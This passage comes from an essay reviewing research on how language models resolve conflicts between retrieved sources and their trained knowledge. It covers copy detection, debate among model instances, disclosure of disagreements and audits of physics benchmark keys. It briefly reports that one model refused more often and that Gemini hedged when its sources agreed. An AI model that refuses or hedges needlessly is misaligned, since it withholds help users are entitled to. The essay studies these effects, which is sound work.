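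Outside information about the panel's accuracy does help. If the panel labels 60% of the comments toxic, and we know that it catches at least 90% of toxic comments and clears at least 80% of harmless ones, the true share of toxic comments must be between 50% and 67%. These limits hold no matter how strongly the models' errors are correlated.

### Finding the copies

If copying distorts the count, software can try to detect it and discount the copied votes. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (2009) identifies shared mistakes as the main clue. Most questions have many possible wrong answers, so independent sources rarely give the same one. An example of a shared mistake is "Commissioned on 1996", which Grokipedia took from Wikipedia.

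Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2015), in *Data Fusion*, quantify this. If two independent sources are each right 80% of the time and there are ten equally likely wrong answers, they give the same wrong answer on 0.2 × 0.2/10 = 0.4% of questions. If one source copies 80% of its answers from the other, the figure rises to 16.1%. Copying therefore makes a shared wrong answer about 40 times as likely, but a shared right answer only 1.2 times as likely (76.8% against 64%).

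Using this clue requires knowing which answers are wrong, which is what the algorithm is meant to determine. It therefore works in rounds, estimating the copying, the right answers and each source's accuracy in turn. Dong and colleagues stress that it must check for copying from the first round. Otherwise a heavily copied source can win the early votes, and the algorithm then treats its mistakes as right answers and its copiers as accurate sources that happen to agree.

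They tested the algorithm on author lists from 877 online bookstores, using the covers of 100 books as the answer key.

| Method | Books with the right authors |
|---|---|
| Simple vote | 71% |
| Weighting stores by estimated accuracy | 79% |
| Discounting copies | 83% |
| Both | 87% |
| Both, with similar author lists supporting each other | 89% |

A vote among only the ten most-copied stores was right on 58% of the books, so being copied often is not a sign of accuracy.

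Bookstores are a favourable case because a store that copies listings tends to copy many of them, and the mistakes accumulate. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) points out that the method is ineffective when sources copy from a good source, because they then share few mistakes. Copying through an intermediary also complicates detection. Shared use of a single press release would be even harder to detect. Two newspapers that research everything else independently might both use it, and one shared mistake among hundreds of independent facts would hardly change the estimate of dependence between them. The algorithm would then give both newspapers almost full weight on the one claim they didn't check. If every source repeats the claim, the algorithm has no basis for marking it wrong.

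### Authority and recency

Another way to weight sources is by reputation. This works if the reputation comes from accuracy on similar questions, or if the source has access to information that others lack. A register of births is a better source for a composer's year of birth than a hundred websites that disagree with it.

When facts conflicted, the models that Schuster and colleagues tested generally followed a conventional ranking, favouring government agencies, then newspapers, then private individuals and social media users. They also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. These preferences may be sensible on average, but the facts in the experiment were invented and equally plausible, so the models could choose between them only by the stated source. Most models still rarely chose "Can't be answered" when it was an option. Llama 3.1 8B gave it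 a probability of less than 2%.

A source's track record should be a better guide than its status, and models do give it more weight. In *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026), models read a message from either a tenured professor or a member of the public, with a strong, poor or unknown record on similar questions. In Qwen3.5-9B, changing the record from poor to strong multiplied the odds of the message's answer by about 1.75, while changing the status multiplied them by only 1.08. The record also mattered more than status in the other two models. But the models couldn't check the record, which was only a phrase in the prompt, so anyone who can write such a phrase can use it to promote a false claim.

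Authority offers little protection when the authorities are the source of the shared error. Medical papers and textbooks, which people would normally use to correct a model, repeated the race adjustment in the kidney formula for two decades. A track record can have the same problem. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key, models that shared its mistakes got inflated scores. A reference work would too if its examiner had learned from the same books.

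Preferring the newest source is right when the answer has changed, as it did when Amazon Web Services replaced its chief executive. A year of birth can't change, so a later date is little evidence that a page is right, and late pages are more likely to be copies. For example, the newspapers that called the coati a Brazilian aardvark were newer than any zoology book. A system that relies on dates must therefore first check whether the answer could have changed. Dates can also help detect copying, and *A Survey on Truth Discovery* describes a method that does this partly from how sources update their entries over time.

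### The model's own confidence

A system can also use the model's answer when the model is confident and the source's answer when the model is uncertain. Models already do this to some extent. Work from 2024 cited by Pham Van and Tran, including the ClashEval study, found that models followed outside evidence more readily when their own answers were uncertain.

This rule requires *calibrated* probabilities, meaning that answers with a probability of 90% are right 90% of the time. Even a calibrated probability can mislead in a conflict. Suppose a model gives 1,000 such answers to yes/no questions, and a reference with independent errors is also right 90% of the time. They will conflict on 180 questions, and the model will be right on 90 of them, or 50%.

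A model can also be confident of a false claim because its training text repeated it, as with the composer's wrong year of birth. Confidence is most useful for catching scattered errors, which the training text rarely repeats, and least useful for catching popular ones, which a reference is also more likely to contain.

### Debate

In a debate, several instances of a model answer separately, read one another's answers and arguments, and then revise their own. This could help if good arguments persuade more often than bad ones, but theorists disagree about when to expect debate to help. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) compares a proof that debate can beat a majority vote under certain conditions with the analysis in *Debate or Vote*, which treats each round as an update on what the other instances said. In that analysis, if an instance's belief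 matches the average belief of those it hears from, debate does not change the expected probability of a right answer.

It can, however, reduce the agents' independence, which a vote depends on. If three independent agents are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right 64.8% of the time. If they first converge on one answer without becoming more accurate, their majority is right 60% of the time.

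Batra and colleagues measured both effects. They had three copies of the same model debate for three rounds. In a control condition, the copies reconsidered their answers for three rounds without seeing each other's answers.

| Change in percentage points | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 4 E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the majority, compared with a vote before the debate | +1.2 | +0.5 (inconclusive) | +1.2 |
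| Unanimous wrong answers, compared with reconsidering alone | +3.1 | +7.4 | +3.6 |

Debate therefore gained about a point of accuracy and produced more of the errors that nobody looking at the answers would notice. On questions where the agents had disagreed at first, twelve rounds reduced three agents to between 1.02 and 1.07 effective votes, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 for agents that worked alone. (For comparison, Kohli found that nine different models were worth about two.)

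Persuasion often happened before the agents wrote any reasoning. When the experimenters interrupted Qwen just after it had read the other answers, 65% of the changes that followed a debate were already in place, compared with 22% of the changes that agents made alone. The arguments that mattered were mainly the ones the agents read. In Qwen, the other agents' reasoning had about twice the effect of their bare answers.

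The debates also favored the majority. When two of the three agents started with the same answer and the debate ended in agreement, all three agreed on that answer 73% to 83% of the time. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) found that majority pressure makes agents less likely to correct errors. The uncommon changes in which a group abandoned a wrong consensus contributed most to accuracy.

Agents that are copies of one model share the same trained knowledge, so if the model has learned the wrong year of birth, they may have nothing to debate. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*, Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025) avoid this by giving each agent a different document. In one example, the documents give three birth years for Michael Jordan: 1963 for the basketball player, 1956 for a professor, and a made-up 1998. The agents keep the first two, which belong to different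 people, and drop 1998 because the agent with that document can't defend it against the others. With Llama 3.3 70B, this method beat existing ones by up to 15.8 points on a test with misinformation and 11.4 points on a test with ambiguous names.

The improvement comes from giving each document its own agent, so that less common answers aren't lost in one long prompt. A false claim that appears in five copied documents would also get five agents. Wang and colleagues report that a large gap remains, especially when the support for different answers is very uneven.

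### A stated prior

None of these rules lets the user say how reliable the sources are in a particular setting. Pham Van and Tran built a system that lets the user do this by setting the context prior π. The system gathers separate evidence about the model's own knowledge.

Before answering, the model draws on its training to write notes about the retrieved facts. Each note confirms or contradicts a fact, adds a missing one, or links a fact to the answer. The system generates notes six times and counts how many runs produce each note. A small network trained on GRACE uses this count and other signals to estimate the probability that the note is true. It then adjusts the estimate for usefulness, so a note with a 50% chance of being true is passed on as 67% likely if it is useful and 20% if it is peripheral. The model receives these notes and the original source in its prompt, and writes an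 answer that separates information in the source from what the model learned in training.

A second small program, the selector, gives each candidate answer a probability of being right. It learned from data in which a quarter of the sources were right, so its probabilities assume that π is 0.25. For any other π, it adjusts the odds of the answers that come from the source:

new odds = old odds × [π/(1 − π)] / [0.25/0.75]

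Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into an addition, which is why this is called a log-odds shift. Suppose the selector assigns the source's answer a probability of 40% and the model's 55%. At π = 0.25 the system gives the model's answer. At π = 0.75 the odds of the source's answer are multiplied by 9, which raises its probability to 86%, so the system gives that answer instead. If no candidate is above 50%, the system doesn't answer.

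On the GRACE questions, with π set to 0.25, the true share of correct sources, the system scored 45.3 using Qwen and 35.0 using Llama, compared with 29.4 and 27.5 for the best existing method. The improvement was greatest where the source was false and Qwen could answer unaided. Qwen answered 8.2% of those questions correctly with plain reading and 67.0% with the notes. The advantage disappeared as the share of correct sources approached 100%, because following the source is then the best policy. Pham Van and Tran developed the system on this same data, and a user would have to estimate π.

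The system did worse on outside data, on which it was run only once, with hypotheses registered in advance. On ClashEval, where 89% of the documents contained a planted error, it scored −29.1 with Llama. This was 11 points better than plain reading, but a system that never answered would have scored 0. GenRead, which ignores the source, scored −9.5 by declining to answer 62% of the questions, although it did far worse on the unaltered documents. Part of the problem was that the selector's probabilities did not transfer to a new kind of text. It gave an average probability of 49% to answers that were right 18% of the time.

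The second outside test used yes/no questions on housing law, where Qwen's own answers were wrong about 60% of the time. The model therefore had little to add to the source, and the system scored 2.0, compared with 11.4 for plain reading. Raising π to 0.99, which means trusting the source almost completely, increased the score to 8.8. The method is useful when the model is accurate on the subject and the sources are unreliable, and a user needs to know that both conditions hold before choosing it.

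It also needs the source and the model to make different mistakes. If a retrieved page gives 1912 as the birth year of the composer born in 1921, and the model learned 1912 from similar pages, all six runs are likely to produce a note that confirms the page. If they do, every candidate answer will be 1912. A low π might lead the system to discount the page, but no value of π can make it answer 1921.

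## Showing the disagreement without settling it

Every rule for picking a side fails on some collection of sources. A system can instead report that the sources disagree, show which source gives which answer, and leave the decision to the user. This avoids a guess but gives the user more work.

### What models tell users now

Models seldom flag a conflict on their own. In the first of two experiments in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, only about a third of responses did so. That experiment used only multiple-choice questions that all five models answered correctly at least 80% of the time without a document.

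The second experiment used more realistic requests. One of its questions describes a young man with a stab wound to the chest, very low blood pressure, swollen neck veins and no audible heart sounds. Doctors should drain the fluid pressing on his heart, but the experimenters' document recommends draining the space around his lungs. The user pastes in this document and asks for help with either personal study notes or an emergency department's treatment protocol.

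The models flagged nearly all the documents with scientifically impossible claims, but only about a quarter of those with fully plausible false claims (the models themselves rated the plausibility). Users therefore got the fewest warnings about the errors they were least likely to notice themselves. The models warned about as often in personal notes as in official documents. GPT-5.4 usually wrote the requested text and was the most likely to correct the false claim, while Claude Sonnet 5 refused more often.

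In the multiple-choice experiment, every model was more likely to keep its own correct answer when it flagged the conflict. Flagging may help a model reject a false document, or a model may flag documents it has already rejected. The experimenters gave the models no standing instructions about conflicts, so a developer might get more warnings by asking for them. Because the questions covered only facts that every model got right on its own, the results don't apply to mistakes that a model shares with the document.

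### Two answers instead of one

One way to make a conflict visible is to have the model give two answers, one from the page and one from its trained knowledge. Aharoni, Neeman and colleagues (2022), in *DisentQA*, trained a model to do this using several versions of each question. For example, one question asks which country borders both Belarus and Romania:

| Passage | Answer from the page | Answer from trained knowledge |
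|---|---|---|
| The original, about Ukraine | Ukraine | Ukraine |
| The same, with "Brazil" in place of "Ukraine" | Brazil | Ukraine |
| Empty, or about something else | Unanswerable | Ukraine |

After this training, the two answers were the same for 93.6% of the original passages but only 18.5% of the altered ones. The empty and irrelevant passages were essential to the training. A model trained without them gave the same answer twice for 92.5% of the altered passages, so it was mostly repeating the passage's answer.

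Even with the full training, the second answer still depended partly on the passage. Asked about "the guy" on *Keeping Up with the Kardashians*, the model gave Scott Disick as its trained-knowledge answer when the passage named one man, and Kanye West when it named another. Disick and West both appeared on the show, but the answer should not have changed with the passage. The training also treated the Natural Questions answer key, which comes from Wikipedia, as the correct "trained knowledge" answer, so the model could learn to present a Wikipedia error as its own knowledge.

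Wang, Feng and colleagues argue in *Resolving Knowledge Conflicts in Large Language Models* (2023) that a model should give users both the passage's answer and its own, and let them choose. They tested whether instructions alone could get GPT-3.5 to do this. They counted the two answers as right if one matched the passage and the other matched the answer the model gave without the passage, so neither had to be true. GPT-3.5 got both right 3% of the time when simply asked for an answer from the passage and another from its own knowledge. With more explicit instructions, such as to disregard the passage for one of the answers, it got both right 57% of the time.

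GPT-3.5 is long obsolete. A developer can avoid the problem by running a model once with the page and once without it, but a single run without the page can still miss a second answer that the model learned.

### A response for each kind of conflict

Giving two answers makes little sense if one of them is merely out of date. *DRAGged into Conflicts* therefore defines a suitable response for each relation between the retrieved pages. Its test contains 458 questions:

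| Relation between the pages | Questions | Expected response |
|---|---|---|
| They agree | 161 | Answer directly, without hedging |
| They give compatible partial answers | 115 | Combine them, without presenting a debate |
| They give conflicting opinions or research findings | 115 | Summarise the positions neutrally |
| Some are out of date | 62 | Give the current answer, perhaps mentioning the older ones |
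| Some contain misinformation | 5 | Ignore the false pages |

With an ordinary prompt, the models followed the appropriate rule in 59% to 68% of their responses. Telling them the correct category raised this by 24 percentage points on average, but having them predict the category first raised it by only 9. Even the best model predicted the right category just 65.3% of the time.

Performance improved the most on questions with conflicting opinions. Without help, Gemini 2.5 Flash handled only 36% of these questions properly. When it failed, it either left out a viewpoint or strongly favoured one. Predicting the category first raised the score to 73%, but made the model slightly worse on questions where the pages agreed.

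Knowing the category hardly affected accuracy. On questions with one right answer, about 90% of Gemini's responses contained that answer, with or without the category. A real system also may not know the correct category, because labelling a page as misinformation requires knowing that it is false. If one page gives a composer's birth year as 1912 and another gives 1921, a system has to decide whether one page is wrong or historians disagree. Of the five rules, only the one for conflicting opinions or findings leaves a disagreement open.

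### Measuring whether an answer admits contrary evidence

A developer who wants a model to acknowledge disagreements needs a way to measure whether it does. *ConflictScore* splits an answer into claims and has a language model compare each claim with every retrieved page. A page can support the claim, contradict it or be irrelevant. The method then calculates two scores:

conflict count = claims with pages on both sides / all claims

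conflict ratio = average over claims of [contradicting pages / (supporting pages + contradicting pages)]

Lower scores are better. A page counts as support even if it supports only part of a claim. This rewards qualified statements, because pages on both sides can support them. An example is a statement that recommends vaccination except for people with severe allergies.

Suppose a search returns three pages about the composer, two that give 1912 and one that gives 1921. How an answer scores then depends on its wording:

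| Answer | Conflict count | Conflict ratio |
|---|---|---|
| "Born in 1912." | 1 | 1/3 |
| "Born in 1912 or 1921, depending on the source." | 0 | 0 |
| "Two pages give 1912. One page gives 1921." | 1 | 1/2 |

The third answer is the most informative, but it gets the worst score if the program splits it into two claims about the composer's birth, each supported by some pages and contradicted by others. *ConflictScore* suggests this splitting as a possible reason why detailed instructions to hedge and name sources did little to lower the conflict count. The count fell only from 0.513 to 0.502 for GPT-5.4-Mini's reports and rose from 0.539 to 0.558 for Qwen3-32B's. The models may have ignored the instructions, or the measure may have missed an improvement.

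The method also gives every page equal weight, so a conspiracy website counts as much as a medical textbook. This partly explains why its feedback led the model to replace some right answers with wrong ones. When asked whether chewing gum is illegal in Singapore, the model correctly answered that only importing and selling it are illegal, then changed its answer because several authoritative-looking pages stated that chewing it was illegal too. Among the questions with detected conflicts, the feedback led Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to correct 37 of 50 wrong answers and to replace 5 of 171 right answers with wrong ones.

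### Deciding when not to answer

Sometimes the retrieved pages don't support any answer. Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *From Evidence to Judgment*, trained four models to work through the evidence in three stages before deciding whether to answer:

1. The model judges whether each page supports an answer, partly supports one or is irrelevant, and notes the key fact and the type of source.
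2. It classifies the relation between the pages, using the five categories from *DRAGged into Conflicts*.
3. It writes an answer with a citation for each sentence, or states that the evidence is insufficient.

The test had 736 questions, and the model should have refused 128 of them. A system that never refused would decide correctly whether to refuse 82.6% of the time, so accuracy is a poor measure. Mishra and colleagues used F1 instead, which combines the share of refusals that were justified with the share of necessary refusals that the model made. A system that refused every question would score about 0.30, and a perfect one would score 1. The models scored at most 0.429 before training and at least 0.826 afterwards.

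The training did not reliably make the answers more accurate. On questions with a single right answer, accuracy improved in only 7 of the 12 combinations of model and prompt, which could easily be chance. The method teaches a model to judge whether the supplied pages support an answer, and false pages can support one too.

*EVIDENTIALRAG* (Hossain, Shayoni and Mridha, 2026) makes a similar decision by calculation. A small language model estimates how strongly each page supports each possible answer and leaves the rest of its belief unassigned. The system combines these estimates into an uncertainty score, which determines whether it answers directly, explains the disagreement or declines to answer.

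For example, two pages might each support a birth year with a belief of 0.8 and leave 0.2 unassigned. If the years differ, the conflict is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The classical formula discards the conflict and rescales the rest, which leaves an uncertainty of only 0.11. The new formula can count all the conflict as uncertainty, for a total of 0.64 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If the years match, the uncertainty falls to 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04.

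That is reasonable if the pages are independent. But the formula has no term for copying, so a page and its copy also produce an uncertainty of 0.04, even if the year is wrong. On a set of ambiguous questions, the system reduced hallucinations, or unsupported statements, from 45.3% with an earlier method to an estimated 34.8%.

### Tracing an answer to training text

A reader who sees that a model and a page disagree may want to know where the model got its answer. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, built a tool that searches for the wording of an answer in the model's training data. It works with OLMo models, because their developers publish all of that data. For each answer, the tool

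1. finds the longest passages that appear word for word in the training data
2. keeps the most distinctive ones, judged by how rare their words are
3. retrieves up to ten documents that contain each passage
4. merges overlapping passages and duplicate documents
5. ranks the documents by relevance to the question and the answer.

The tool takes about 4.5 seconds for a typical answer, even though the training data contains 4.6 trillion tokens. In one example, the model's answer included the claim that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, and the tool found documents with the same wording. Users can usually follow a link to the original web page and judge its reliability.

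The tool can sometimes reveal a shared source. If it traces the composer's wrong birth year to the same press release in both the training data and the search results, the reader learns that the model and the page don't independently confirm each other.

Liu and colleagues warn that a match doesn't show that the document caused the answer or supports it. The search also favours the model's answer, since a search for the words "was born in 1912" will not return the pages that give 1921. If 90 documents contain the matching sentence, the user will see at most ten of them and will not see how many other documents disagree.

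Paraphrases are another problem. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested the tool on code with renamed variables. The tool did much worse than a competing method on snippets longer than 15 tokens, because every changed name interrupted a match. Rewritten news stories would probably cause similar trouble. Most companies also don't publish their training data, so outsiders can't build such a tool for their models.

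### Attribution and due weight

When sources disagree, Wikipedia's neutrality policy requires an article to represent all significant views from reliable sources in proportion to their prominence in those sources, a principle editors call *due weight*. Editors also attribute an opinion to the people who hold it instead of stating it as fact. A minority view gets less space than the mainstream one, and a fringe view may get none, so the article on the Earth does not treat its shape as an open question.

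Due weight avoids some problems of weighting every page equally, but it requires a judgement about which sources are reliable. It also protects little against an error that the reliable sources share. For two decades, a fair summary of the medical literature would have presented the race adjustment for kidney function as the mainstream view.

The next table shows how these methods might handle the composer's birth year. The model learned 1912 in training. Two music websites also give 1912, but a biographical dictionary gives the correct year, 1921.

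| Method | Possible answer |
|---|---|
| Silent choice | Born in 1912. |
| Two answers, with the dictionary as the page | The dictionary gives 1921. The model's trained knowledge gives 1912. |
| Response rule for misinformation | Born in 1921. (Or 1912, if the system rejects the wrong page.) |
| Response rule for conflicting findings | Sources disagree about the year of birth. Two websites give 1912 and a dictionary gives 1921. |
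| Revision using *ConflictScore* | Born in 1912 or 1921, depending on the source. |
| Trained reasoning, if the model finds no adequate support | The evidence is insufficient to answer. |
| Tracing to training text | Born in 1912, with links to training documents that contain the same words. |
| Wikipedia's rules | Born in 1921, according to the dictionary. Some websites give 1912. |

The Wikipedia-style answer is probably the most useful, but an editor can write it only after judging the dictionary more reliable than the websites.

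### Slanted summaries of balanced sources

When sources disagree about a year, an answer can easily give both years. But news stories contain far more facts than a short answer can hold, so the model must omit most of them. In *Can RAG-Based QA Stay Neutral?*, Lai, Zou and colleagues (2026) studied how these omissions affect answers to 1,907 questions about American politics. For each question, they gave models three articles on the same event, one each from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet.

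The researchers first had a model answer each question from one article at a time and split these answers into about 71,400 facts. Programs then identified about 5,200 slanted facts, which appeared on only one side and could sway a reader, whether or not they were true. An article about a congressional election, for example, might dwell on a presidential rally and say little about the fraud allegations that had forced a new vote.

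Balanced sources did not produce neutral answers. In a test of eight models on 500 of the questions, slanted facts made up 8% to 12% of the facts in the answers. Newer and larger models were no better. A contradiction detector could miss all of this slant, as it could in the two encyclopedias' sentences about Governor DeWine.

Lai and colleagues tried four ways of reducing the slant, and all of them worked mainly by making the answers less informative. The most effective one trained models to prefer less slanted answers. It reduced the share of slanted facts in Qwen2-7B's answers from 10.0% to 2.4%, but it also reduced the share of neutral facts the answers covered from 54% to 21%.

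The results don't show a consistent political preference. Four models reproduced slightly more of the slanted facts from the right than from the centre, but the difference wasn't statistically significant for any single model. Several newer models were most likely to reproduce the centre's slanted facts. The labels are also uncertain, because people often disagree about what could sway a reader. Agreement between the programs and human annotators was only moderate (Cohen's kappa of 0.45).

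### False balance

Showing both sides can mislead when one side is much better supported. In *DRAGged into Conflicts*, one question is when the fifth season of the television series *Prison Break* came out. The season premiered on April 4, 2017 and ended on May 30, but one page gives May 30 as the release date. A response that reported both dates counted as a failure because it presented the wrong date as a second valid answer.

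The stakes are higher for the patient with the stab wound. Presenting the two procedures as competing medical opinions would disclose the conflict but also make the wrong treatment look acceptable. A doctor with a few minutes to act needs to know that one of the procedures is wrong.

Models can also express unwarranted doubt. In a sample of Gemini's failures, *DRAGged into Conflicts* found that the model often hedged or listed several possible answers even though the pages agreed or one was simply newer. Users may stop paying attention to such warnings if they see them on ordinary facts.

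Listing two answers side by side may suggest that they are equally likely to be right. One remedy is to show the probability that each is right. Pham Van and Tran's selector calculates these probabilities, but only if someone specifies how reliable the sources are.

### Leaving the choice to the reader

Whether showing readers both answers improves decisions depends on how well they choose between them. In the example of 1,000 yes/no questions, always following the reference gives the right answer in 69% of conflicts when the errors are independent and in 86% when they have a correlation of 0.5. Showing both answers beats that rule only if readers choose correctly more often than that, and readers who pick at random are right half the time.

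There is little direct evidence on how well people choose. *First Impressions* (2026) studied what happens when an AI summary and user reviews conflict. Participants considered the information sufficient 89.3% of the time when the two agreed, and still did 80.6% of the time when they conflicted. When the two differed, participants said they trusted the reviews more, which helps them only if the reviews are more accurate.

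Citations may not make readers more careful either. *The Rise of AI Search* (2026) found that references increased people's trust in AI search results. It also found less variety in AI answers than in traditional search results, so users may see fewer of the disagreements that a page of links would show. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) found that one-sided summaries, which emphasised either the benefits or the harms of an issue, had more influence on people who trusted AI more.

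Defenders of disclosure can reply that a silent choice is worse, because it gives the reader no reason to check. Wang and colleagues make this argument when they call for models to leave the decision to users. Wikipedia editors who used CLAIRE found more inconsistencies because it showed them passages they could compare. Even a few words may help. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) cites an earlier study in which phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" made people less likely to rely on wrong AI answers.

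The closest test of whether disclosure prompts checking used notes about AI use rather than conflicting sources. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) showed 40 people news stories with no note, a one-line note or a detailed one. Both notes made people check sources more often, but the detailed note had a larger effect and was the only one that reduced trust. If notes about conflicting sources work the same way, a single line could encourage checking without making readers distrust the whole answer. But checking a source is only useful if the reader can judge it, and a reader who looks up the two music websites will find 1912 on both.

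### When every source agrees

These methods work only if at least one source differs from the others. If the dictionary also gave 1912, the model's two answers would match, the conflict count would be zero, and the trained models would probably treat the evidence as sufficient.

Shared omissions are just as hard to disclose. Lai and colleagues measured completeness by comparing each answer with the facts drawn from the three articles. If all three outlets left out an important fact, an answer could leave it out too and still count as complete.

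Attribution still has some value in these cases. If "Born in 1912" is followed by "according to two music websites", readers know where to start checking and can at least see that nobody has consulted the register of births.

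## What evidence from outside can settle

If a model, two websites and a dictionary all wrongly give 1912 as a composer's year of birth, comparing them further will not reveal the mistake, but checking the register of births can. A clerk may have written down the wrong date in the register, but could not have copied it from a press release published decades later. The register is therefore an *anchor*, a source whose errors do not come from the sources being compared. Even an imperfect anchor makes it possible to detect an error that every judge shares, which scores alone cannot reveal.

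Whether something is an anchor depends on the comparison. If the dictionary's editors took the date from the register, checking the dictionary against the register can reveal a misprint in the dictionary but not a mistake by the clerk, because both books would contain it.

### What each anchor costs and reaches

The most direct way to settle a question about the physical world is to measure. A hospital can measure a patient's kidney filtration rate instead of estimating it from creatinine, and the result doesn't depend on textbook claims about race. But the measurement takes much more work than a blood test, and the result applies only to that patient at that time.

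Questions about the past usually need an original record, such as a birth register or a court file, and such records cover only what somebody wrote down at the time. Bradley and colleagues needed one, the official count of vaccine doses, to measure the Facebook survey's bias. Looking up a record may take minutes if it is digitised, but a paper record may require a trip to an archive.

A formal proof can settle questions in mathematics and some questions about software. Someone states the claim in a formal language, and a program such as Lean checks that every step follows from the axioms. It doesn't matter if a language model wrote the proof, because the checker doesn't rely on anything the model learned. Translating an ordinary question into a formal one takes much of the effort and is also the weak point. If a model gets the meaning slightly wrong in translation, Lean will certify the answer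 to a different question.

Experts can recheck answers in almost any subject by working them out again or going back to the evidence behind them. This takes many hours of skilled work, and the experts' independence is hard to guarantee.

All these checks take too much work to apply to a million answers, but someone can apply them to a random sample. Checking the sample gives an estimate of the error rate for the whole collection, though it doesn't identify the wrong answers outside the sample.

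### Re-grading six physics tests

When a model's answer conflicts with a test's answer key, evaluators usually mark the model wrong. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, asked physicists to re-examine such conflicts on six tests, mainly using answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol. The reviewers recorded a benchmark error if the question or its key was defective. They recorded a grader error if the key and the model were both right but the marking program failed to recognise the model's answer. They counted only the remaining cases as the model's mistakes.

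| Test | Benchmark errors | Grader errors | Model errors | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 13 | 40 | 3 | 26.5% | 90.2% |
| PRISM-Physics | 26 | 48 | 0 | 13.0% | 94.6% |
| UGPhysics | 18 | 3 | 1 | 83.0% | 92.1% |
| HLE-Physics | 86 | 4 | 8 | 47.3% | 78.7% |
| CMT-Benchmark | 30 | unknown | 2 | 61.0% | 87.2% |
| CritPt | 21 | unknown | 5 | 32.3% | 87.5% |
| **All** | 194 | 95 | 19 | | |

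The scores are GPT-5.6-Sol's averages over several attempts at each question. In one grader error, the model gave the tension in a rope as *P*/(3√6) and the key gave it as √6*P*/18. These are equal, but the grading program gave no credit. In one benchmark error, the question asked for the ratio of two quantities of the form 1 − cos θ, and the key was −√2, which is impossible because neither quantity can be negative. The right answer is 2 − √2, and the key's author made an arithmetic error in the final step.

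The total of 308 combines two kinds of count. On the first four tests, reviewers examined the 250 questions on which the original graders had rejected the model's answers. They attributed 143 of these rejections to the benchmark, 95 to the grader and 12 to the model. On CMT-Benchmark and CritPt, they reviewed questions whether or not the model had missed them, so the 51 benchmark errors there are flawed questions that the model did not necessarily miss.

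The scores also rose for different reasons on different tests. Reviewers dropped the flawed questions from the first four tests. On PHYBench, this could have raised the score to at most 30.5% (26.5 right answers out of 87 remaining questions), so most of the improvement came from better grading. On HLE-Physics, the original score equaled 95.5 right answers out of 202. If all of those were among the 116 remaining questions, the score on them was already 82%, so dropping questions could account for the whole rise.

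On these four tests, the reviewers looked for flaws only in questions where the model and the key had conflicted. They never examined the 252 questions on which the graders had accepted an answer, and some of those keys may be wrong in the same way as the model. Dropping a question with a wrong key is no loss, but checking only the conflicts is close to discrepant resolution, which the FDA advises against.

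CMT-Benchmark suggests that accepted answers to flawed questions could be common. Reviewers checked all 50 of its questions and found 30 flawed. Before the audit, the grader had accepted 122 of GPT-5.6-Sol's 200 attempts, four per question. The 20 sound questions can account for at most 80 of these, so at least 42 accepted answers were to flawed questions. These need not all be shared errors, since a flaw might be a missing assumption that the model guessed correctly.

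CritPt's official answers are secret, so the reviewers worked out their own. Graded against these answers on the original questions, the model scored 82.6% on the 56 challenges they reviewed. Its official score on all 70 challenges was 32.3%, which would be at most about 40% on those 56, even if it had failed the other 14. The gap between 40% and 82.6% must come from differences in the answers, the grading or the test conditions. In a separate audit, Anthropic corrected 31 of CritPt's problem statements, and its Claude Fable 5.1 then scored 88.4%.

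HLE-Physics is part of Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 difficult questions in many subjects. In 2025 FutureHouse, a research organisation that develops AI for science, used human reviewers and AI to audit the chemistry and biology questions. It found that about 29% had answers that were wrong or misleading when judged against published literature, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. The test's creators had allowed experts only a few minutes to review each question and had not required a full check of the answer. Comparing answers with published literature can catch errors that such a quick review misses, but it does little to catch errors that the literature itself repeats.

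### Estimating the context prior by hand

Pham Van and Tran's system needs a value for π, the chance that the retrieved source is right. A hand-checked sample can provide it, as long as the sample is random and includes cases where the source and the model agree.

Take the 1,000 yes/no questions again, with a correlation of 0.5 between the two sets of errors, and suppose an expert checks 100 of them at random. A typical result would be 78 questions that both sides got right, 12 that only the reference got right, 2 that only the model got right and 8 that both got wrong. The reference is right on 90, so the estimate of π is 0.9. For an observed share *p* in a sample of *n*, the Wilson interval, a standard 95% interval for proportions, is

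[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96

The range here is 83% to 94%. If the expert checked 400 questions and found the same share, the range would be 87% to 93%, so halving the width takes four times as many questions. Ansari and colleagues asked each contributor for 30 reviews. At that rate, two reviews of each of 400 questions would take 27 people.

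The same 100 checks also uncover shared errors. The interval for the rate of joint errors runs from 4% to 15%, while independent errors would produce a rate of about 2%. But if an expert checks 100 answers on which the model and its sources agree and finds no mistakes, the true error rate could still be as high as 3%.

An expert who checked only conflicts would learn which side is usually right in a conflict, but not π, the share of all keys that are sound. Excluding grader errors, the physics reviewers upheld the key in 12 of 155 conflicts on the first four tests, or 8% (interval 4.5% to 13%). That is a good reason to doubt those keys when GPT-5.6-Sol contradicts them, though not when a much weaker model does. Estimating π requires considering all 502 questions on the four tests. Reviewers found 107 keys sound and 143 questions flawed, and left 252 unchecked, so π could be anywhere from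 21% to 72%.

An estimate also applies only to the collection it came from. At least 43% of the HLE-Physics questions were flawed, compared with at least 18% of the UGPhysics sample.

### Contaminated anchors

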